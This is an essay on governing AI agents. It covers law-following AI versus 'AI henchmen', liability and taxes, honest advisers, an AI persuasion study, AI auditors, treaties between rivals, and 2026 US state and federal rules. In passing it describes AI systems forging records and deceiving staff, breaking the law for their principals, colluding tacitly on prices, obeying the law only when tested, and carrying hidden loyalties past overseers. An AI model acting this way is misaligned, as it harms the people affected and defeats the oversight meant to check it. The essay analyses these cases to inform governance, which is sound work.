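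Governments that want to abuse their power also need people to carry out their orders. *Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan et al., 2025) argues that some soldiers, police and civil servants would refuse to help an elected leader become a dictator. Officials who break the law can be jailed or sued. An AI agent that does whatever its principal wants removes both checks, because it has no conscience and no punishment to fear.

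Their prison example shows how much can depend on having a person to hold responsible. A prisoner needs a daily dose of medicine to save his eyesight. After he is rude to a guard, the warden forges a doctor's note that stops the medicine, leaving him with permanent damage. In the United States he could sue the warden under a federal civil rights law, and the state would probably pay the damages on the warden's behalf. If an AI warden did the same, he couldn't sue it, because it is not a legal person. He couldn't sue the medical staff either, because the AI had deceived them, and in some states he couldn't sue the state directly because it is immune.

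### What kind of failure this is

Korinek and Balwit count all these cases as alignment problems, treating society as the principal. Some go further and argue that an AI system isn't aligned if it lets its owner take part in a competition that ruins everyone, including the owner. Others reply that a system that does what its user wants is aligned, even if things still go wrong. They prefer this narrower meaning because researchers can work on obedience without first settling what society wants. A system that overrode its owner for the good of society would also be harder to correct if it was wrong about what was good for society.

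The cases also resemble misuse. That term fits a criminal gang or the prison warden well, because they set out to hurt somebody. It fits the factory owner less well, because the owner would be happy to earn the profit without hurting anyone, and B may be legal.

A structural risk, in Zwetsloot and Dafoe's sense, is one that no single actor can do much about. Whether the factory is such a risk depends on how many factories there are. If there is only one, its owner can end the harm by switching to A. If ten competing factories all use B, one owner who switches removes 8 of the 80 units of harm and has less to invest than the other nine. The owner may soon lose the business to them, and the harm then comes back.

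So the category does affect what people should do, which Wei Dai had asked about. The owners need a rule that applies to all of them at once, because persuading or punishing one owner out of ten would achieve little.

### Liability and taxes

One such rule makes principals pay for the harm their AI systems do, much as many legal systems make employers pay for wrongs that employees commit at work. For the factory, this is similar to the levy. If the neighbours have a probability p of winning full compensation in court, B earns 12 − 8p on average, so the owner switches to A if p is more than a quarter.

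Insurance can undo this. If an insurer charges the factory a premium of 1 whichever process it uses, A earns 9 and B earns 11, so the owner goes back to B. To prevent that, the insurer would have to charge more for B, which requires knowing about the harm. *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Winter and colleagues, 2026) reports that insurance doesn't seem to have improved security practices in cybersecurity, which may be a similar market. Some participants at the workshop were more optimistic about adapting the law on employers or corporations to AI. Few disputed that liability would restrain a government's AI agents less than it restrains human officials.

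Liability can also be unfair. A principal might give a harmless instruction that the system commits a crime to carry out. Making the principal pay for all the harm may be too harsh, but if nobody pays, the victim bears the loss.

Taxes have an advantage over bans when an activity does some good. If B cost outsiders only 1, it would produce a net 12 − 1 = 11, more than A. A full tax would leave B in use, whereas a ban would force the factory back to A and lose 1. Korinek and Balwit suggest taxes or user fees on automation that destroys jobs and on tracking people, with the money from tracking going to the people tracked. They also propose impact assessments for AI projects with broad effects, like the environmental studies governments require before an airport is built, because operators often have little reason to look for harm they don't pay for.

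All of these tools require someone to decide what counts as harm. Polluted air is a fairly easy case. When an AI system puts people out of work, their loss comes through lower wages, and people disagree about how much of it the operator should have to pay.

### AI that obeys the law

Liability and taxes change what a principal wants. O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan instead propose limiting what an AI system will do for its principal. They contrast law-following AI, which refuses to break the law even when its principal tells it to, with "AI henchmen", which break the law whenever doing so serves the principal. A henchman may still obey most laws to avoid getting caught, as a drug smuggler keeps to the speed limit.

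Suppose process B is illegal, but the chance of having to pay for the harm is only one in twenty. A henchman picks B, which earns 12 − 0.4 = 11.6 on average, while a law-following system picks A. Since the law-following system doesn't weigh the chance of detection, it protects the neighbours even when the regulator measures almost nothing.

Older proposals for law-following AI required programmers to translate laws into code. O'Keefe and colleagues think this is no longer necessary because language models can read statutes and court decisions. They propose imposing legal duties directly on AI agents without making the agents legal persons. Hernandez Delgado (2025), in *The Law-Following AI Framework*, looks for existing legal models for this status, including one in Spanish law. The duties would cover the most important laws, such as core parts of criminal and constitutional law. The case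 is strongest for government, where an operator might have to show that an agent follows the law before using it. An AI warden that met this standard would, for example, refuse to forge a doctor's note.

They prefer the law to moral principles as a constraint because elected legislatures make it, its sources are written down, and courts can settle disputes about what it means.

The first difficulty is that many principals would rather have a henchman than an AI that follows the law. O'Keefe and colleagues admit that "every inherent law-following constraint is a tax on the principal's goals". This is another alignment tax, and competitors may refuse to accept it unless the law requires them to. O'Keefe and colleagues suggest that one way to enforce the requirement is to keep henchmen off large-scale computing infrastructure.

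Someone also has to check that a system follows the law. Models have improved quickly at legal reasoning. According to the workshop proceedings, GPT-3.5 earned no better than a B on law school exams in 2022, and OpenAI's o3 earned several A+ grades in 2025. But a system that knows the law might still break it, or obey it only when it is being tested. Debate and ELK would be useful here, provided the overseer works for the public and not the principal.

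A commenter on *Law-Following AI 1*, an early post in the series from which the proposal grew, argued that the idea is unnecessary because an AI that follows human preferences will obey any obviously good law anyway. The author replied that he meant only a defined set of laws, and that most people would rather live among agents that scrupulously followed the law. The commenter's argument also depends on whose preferences the AI follows. The neighbours would like the factory to obey a law against process B, but the system works for the owner.

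Others worry that the systems would follow the law too strictly. People often dislike perfect enforcement even of laws they support, such as speed limits, and legislators may have written some rules without expecting them to be applied every time. Designers would also have to choose how a system interprets unclear laws, for instance by their exact words or by their purpose. A choice built into millions of agents could favour companies over consumers, or the reverse, without a court ever deciding the question. Several workshop participants feared that giving duties to AI agents would distract attention from the companies that make them.

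The most serious limit is that harmful conduct may be legal. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (2026) warns that some actions that are harmless when a person does them become harmful when AI systems do them at great speed or scale. For example, large numbers of agents might learn to get around rules designed to stop people from manipulating financial markets. Many laws also depend on intent, which is hard to establish for a machine. The agents in Fish and colleagues' experiment kept prices high without ever making an agreement, so a system that had learned to avoid illegal price-fixing agreements might still keep prices high.

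AI systems could also influence which conduct is legal. *Superintelligence and Law* (2026) raises the prospect of AI agents that help to make and enforce the laws that govern them. Suppose process B is legal and the legislature is considering a ban. The owner would lose 2 a year under the ban, so spending up to that amount on lobbying against it is worthwhile. An honest, law-abiding AI system could run that campaign. The neighbours together lose 8 a year to process B, but if there are a million of them, none has much reason to pay for a campaign supporting the ban.

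## Using overseen AI to regulate and to make agreements

If each of the million neighbours harmed by process B already had an AI system that honestly served them, the systems could work out what each household was losing, explain it, and organise a joint campaign that took each person almost no time.

Scalable oversight might therefore reduce the harm from competition and externalities, even though it addresses neither directly. People usually deal with such harms by detecting them, inspecting the firms responsible, and making laws or agreements. AI systems that people could trust would make all of this easier. Shulman and Greenblatt both use versions of this argument against those who expect well-aligned systems to collectively cause a disaster.

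### Asking an honest adviser

Greenblatt's version needs an AI system that forecasts well and reports its forecasts honestly, and a person with power who consults it. Before handing more decisions to AI, for example, board members would ask the system what would happen under several arrangements and reject any in which it forecasts that they would lose control. Greenblatt doesn't think this requires goodwill or cooperation, because directors, shareholders and officials want to keep their own power. If a few organisations went wrong anyway, AI advisers would alert other people, who could go to court. He admits that everyone could protect their own position and still lose nearly everything to the side effects of what others do, though he sees no very plausible way for that to happen.

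His critics doubted that the right people would ask the adviser, or act on its answer. Prime ministers and chief executives serve the institutions they lead as well as direct them, so an official who learns that citizens are losing influence may still do what keeps the ministry running. The adviser's own rules could also limit its help. If its overseers work for the government, it might tell a citizen that the government needs radical reform, then decline to help bring it about. This matters less where people can pursue reform legally, since even an adviser that follows the law could help with an election campaign or a court case.

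Competition is a bigger difficulty. One critic imagined an honest system that offers its principal a successor that will beat the competition but has only a 90 percent chance of being aligned. A principal who fears losing might accept. If every successor makes a similar offer and the risks are independent, the chance that all of them are aligned falls to 48 percent after seven rounds, even without any deception.

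The same critic described two teams of people and AI systems. Team A asks its AI to make the team as powerful as possible by the end of the week. Team B asks for the same thing, on condition that its people stay in charge. If only the more powerful team survives, it will be team A, and its people will no longer be in charge. Greenblatt asked why only one team should survive. The answer depends on how much the condition slows team B down. As in the two-firm example, a slight slowdown would leave team B nearly level with its rival for years, but a large one could ruin it. An honest adviser can tell team B how large the slowdown will be but can't remove it.

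### Advice that steers

An adviser that knows more than its principal can also change the principal's mind, for good reasons or bad ones. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI systems with skilled human persuaders in four experiments involving 6,923 people. In three of them, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100 before and after discussing it by text with a person or an AI system trying to persuade them. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters helped choose the topics, had about eight hours of paid preparation, and could win up to £1,000.

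The debaters raised agreement by 8.3 points compared with a neutral chat, and professional canvassers raised it by 6.9. The AI systems raised it by 4 to 8 points more than any group of people did. Among participants who initially opposed a proposal, 48 percent supported it after talking to an AI system, compared with 24 to 34 percent after talking to a person.

The researchers then let 43 of the debaters practise against the AI and see what it would have written at any point in their earlier conversations. This made no significant difference. The AI's replies had averaged 294 words and arrived almost instantly, while the debaters wrote about 54 words in 95 seconds. When the researchers limited the AI to human length and speed, it did no better than the coached debaters.

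The advantage therefore seems to come from quantity. The AI made about 37 checkable claims per conversation without limits and about 12 with them. Across all the groups, the number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did. Participants also couldn't tell when their partner was misleading them. The share of false claims was almost unrelated to whether they thought their partner had lied, and they felt as well informed by false claims as by true ones.

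In the fourth experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. Canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity for seven years increased the average gift by 6.6 pence, and Claude Opus 4.6 increased it by 21.3 pence. Most of the effects faded. Five to ten months after the conversations about policy, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. But the fading matters little if a board signs a contract on the day it receives the advice.

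These systems were told to persuade, which an honest adviser would not be. Participants were also paid volunteers talking to strangers, so the results may not carry over to directors who have used the same adviser for years. Still, the results suggest that a board couldn't tell from a conversation whether its adviser was honest. Someone would have to check the claims, perhaps with a second system rewarded for finding errors. A limit on length might help, as it did with the critic in Kenton and colleagues' maths experiment, but the volunteers felt they learned less from the AI when it had to be brief.

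Hackenburg and colleagues also point out that the companies that build persuasive systems can decide which positions their models argue for. That would give those companies influence even if every voter and politician had equal access to the systems. But cheap persuasion could also help small charities and activists compete with richer opponents, and it might help the million neighbours in the same way.

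### Auditing firms at their own speed

*What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* describes automated companies that human regulators lose track of. An AI auditor could follow far more transactions than a human inspector if the law required companies to keep complete records and give the auditor access to them. The regulator would also need clear rules to check the records against and the power to penalise violations.

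Suppose the companies make a million transactions a day, 100 of which break the rules. An auditor that catches 90 percent of violations and wrongly flags one lawful transaction in a thousand would raise 90 genuine alarms and about 1,000 false ones. A second auditor could re-examine them. If it kept 90 percent of the genuine alarms and 5 percent of the false ones, human investigators would receive about 131 cases a day, 81 of them genuine. The two auditors would miss 19 violations a day, and the companies' systems could learn which kinds get through. If the second auditor were a copy of the first and made the same mistakes, investigators would receive all 1,090 alarms.

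The auditor also depends on the records being true. If companies falsify them, the regulator needs independent evidence, such as satellite images or unannounced factory visits. The regulator must also keep the auditor independent, by paying it directly or in some other way, as the Gujarat experiment showed.

A perfect audit might still find nothing illegal, because low prices protect the companies in Critch's story from antitrust cases. But it could show, years before any shortage, that the companies will run down the farmland and drinking water. That would give legislators a reason to change the law and governments a reason to agree on common rules, as Shulman expects the great powers to do when they learn of a common danger.

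### Agreements between rivals

The boards in Critch's story never agree to slow down. One commenter asked why the automated chief executives wouldn't arrange an agreement for them. Each system could warn its own board, propose a joint plan, and approach the other companies, where many of the systems would be trying to do the same.

AI systems could search for terms that leave every company better off than the race does, and check that every company keeps to them. A shared inspector might examine each company's training records and report only whether the company had stayed within the limit, so rivals wouldn't have to show each other their secrets.

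Suppose two companies each earn 10 a year under an agreement to slow down, and 6 a year if both race. A company that secretly breaks the agreement earns 14 a year until the other finds out, after which both race. Over ten years, a company that keeps the agreement earns 100. If it cheats and its rival finds out after t years, it earns

14t + 6(10 − t) = 60 + 8t

This comes to 68 if the rival finds out after one year and 124 if it finds out after eight. Cheating is worthwhile only if it stays hidden for more than five years, so fast inspection could sustain the agreement without outside enforcement.

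The result changes if brief cheating produces a permanent lead. If one year of secret racing lets the cheater earn 12 a year for the remaining nine years, it earns 14 + 9 × 12 = 122, and a rival who finds out after a year is too late to prevent this. AI that helps build its own successors could produce such a lead. Inspectors would then have to find violations within weeks, before the cheater secured its lead.

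Antitrust law may also prevent an agreement, and Critch gives it as one reason the boards fail to reach one. Competition law in many countries treats rivals' promises to produce less as harmful to their customers. Regulators have good reason to be suspicious, because an agreement to slow down for safety can look much like an agreement to raise prices. The law could therefore deter companies from openly agreeing to slow down, while doing little about pricing agents like Fish and colleagues', which need no agreement. A government could solve this by imposing the limit itself or exempting particular agreements, but its rules wouldn't bind companies abroad.

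According to one published forecast, American and Chinese AI systems could jointly design a third system whose overriding duty would be to enforce a treaty between the two states, even if either later ordered it not to. Each state would have to be sure that the other hadn't built a hidden loyalty into the system. Checking for one is a harder version of the backdoor game, which the overseers in Engels and colleagues' experiment usually lost when their opponent was much stronger.

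### Can cooperation wait for better AI?

Critch and his commenters disagreed about whether researchers need to study cooperation between AI systems now if aligned systems will be good at making agreements.

Kosoy understood Critch to be arguing that alignment always puts a system at some disadvantage, so systems that can't cooperate will sacrifice it to stay competitive, while systems that can cooperate will agree not to. On this argument, companies will also want cooperative systems once researchers know how to build them, because cooperation is beneficial. Kosoy replied that people could ask the first aligned systems to design cooperative ones, and that even an uncooperative system would have a reason to make itself cooperative if it thought there was a small chance that its rivals would do the same. She found it plausible, though not certain, that solving alignment for single systems would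 be enough.

Another commenter gave an example in which it would not be enough. Two systems each have a goal that is 90 percent human values and 10 percent control of resources, and their developers have trained them to play the best response to a powerful rival's actions. The only stable outcome might be a ruthless competition for resources that leaves the Earth uninhabitable. The commenter suggested training the systems to do what a well-informed person would approve of, so that they would compete like this only if they expected that person to approve. This is an advantage of judging plans in advance instead of rewarding results, although the person would still have to understand where the competition was heading.

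Shulman was sceptical of work on multi-agent reinforcement learning, in which several AI systems learn by interacting. He argued that smart, aligned systems could do that research themselves, and that the more important coordination problems arise earlier, among the people developing AI. Critch's story also depends on early choices by people, because the boards give up their check-ins before any system has negotiated an alternative. Critch expects companies to release a system once it is reliable enough to give them an advantage, which is a lower standard than being safe in an economy full of such systems.

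Some researchers who study conflict between AI systems conclude that developers can't safely leave the problem to the systems. Developers can still choose between building separate, compatible systems and building a single joint system. Later systems may find it harder to coordinate, for instance if they have already committed to threats. The joint system looks better for the world, but developers may have their own reasons to prefer separate ones.

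Christiano thinks that reasonably aligned AI systems will face much the same coordination problems as people do, so he would expect improving cooperation among existing people and institutions to help more than most technical work on multi-agent learning. He also argues for working on alignment early, because research fields grow slowly and AI may advance too fast for last-minute solutions. The same argument applies to work on cooperation.

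Some of the work can probably wait for better assistants, which could take over much of bargaining theory. But they would come too late to help with the first rules on inspection, the pace of development and which agreements are legal, because people are already negotiating those.

### What people had set up by late 2026

How well such an arrangement works depends on who measures, who sees the result, and who can act on it.

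| Arrangement | Who measures | Who sees the result | Who can act on it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois audit law | An independent auditor that the developer hires | Two state offices, and the public in redacted form | The state's attorney general |
| White House accord | Company teams and outside auditors | A committee of the company's board | The company |
| Embedded evaluators | Outsiders with employee-level access | The evaluators and the company | The company |

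The governor of Illinois signed the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act in July 2026. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) explains that developers with more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year must hire an independent auditor every year. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes this as a move from relying on developers' own reports, as California and New York do, to independent verification. The act takes effect in January 2027, and the audits start a year later. According to MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight*, the delay gives people time to build the necessary expertise.

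The auditor will check whether a company follows a safety framework it wrote itself. LegiScan's *IL SB0315* lists subjects that the framework must cover, including catastrophic risks, cybersecurity and internal use of the company's models, but a company that promises less still gives the auditor less to check. A summary by the software reseller Carahsoft adds that the auditor must have no financial interest in the developer and that a redacted report must appear within 30 days. But the developer still hires the auditor, the arrangement that the Gujarat reform replaced.

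Only the attorney general can enforce the act, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The larger fine is at most 0.6 percent of annual revenue for any company the audit rule covers, and 0.006 percent for a company that earns $50 billion. Such a company might worry more about bad publicity. The act is also narrow. CBS News' *Illinois Gov. JB Pritzker calls for federal AI regulations* reports that its definition of catastrophic risk includes a foreseeable danger of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people in one incident. A pricing system that overcharges millions of shoppers would fall far below that threshold.

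The White House accord of September 2026 covers OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Google, xAI and Nvidia. According to CBS News, the companies agree to monitor their models' capabilities, use outside auditors, and have a committee of directors oversee the reports. The accord is voluntary and not legally binding. Its reports go to directors, the same kind of people who give up their check-ins in Critch's story. A director who reads a worrying report can act on it, but has no assurance that rival companies will do the same.

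Embedded evaluators may learn more than an annual auditor, because they see a company's work as it happens. Anthropic and OpenAI have promised to accept them, but a company can withdraw a voluntary promise, as Anthropic did with its promise to pause. OpenAI has also proposed safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. A company is well placed to write one because it knows the most about its own system, but this limits what the company can do only if somebody else can reject the case and delay the release.

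Axios reported in September that the United States and China had agreed to a dialogue on what Washington calls "super intelligence", and the US government announced a channel for AI incidents. Such a channel could help prevent something like Critch's flash war. But it would carry only what each government chose to report, so it would not reveal secret cheating on an agreement to slow down.

Congress may replace the state laws. The bipartisan FRONTIER Act would itself require independent evaluation, according to *How GCs Can Assess The Risks Of Emerging AI Laws* (Benedetto and Lewis, 2026). *EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (Broadband Breakfast, 2026) reports that the bill would also stop states from imposing new obligations on developers in three areas, including third-party auditing. In November, one of the bill's sponsors, Lori Trahan, proposed letting states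 keep any rules that protect people better than the federal ones.

*Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) describes a December debate on whether federal law should override state AI laws. An industry representative argued that conflicting state rules are especially costly for small companies. Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator from Utah, objected to a provision that would override state laws for three years, which he called "a lifetime in AI". Illinois's first audits are due in 2028, so a federal law with that provision could block them before anyone knows whether they work.
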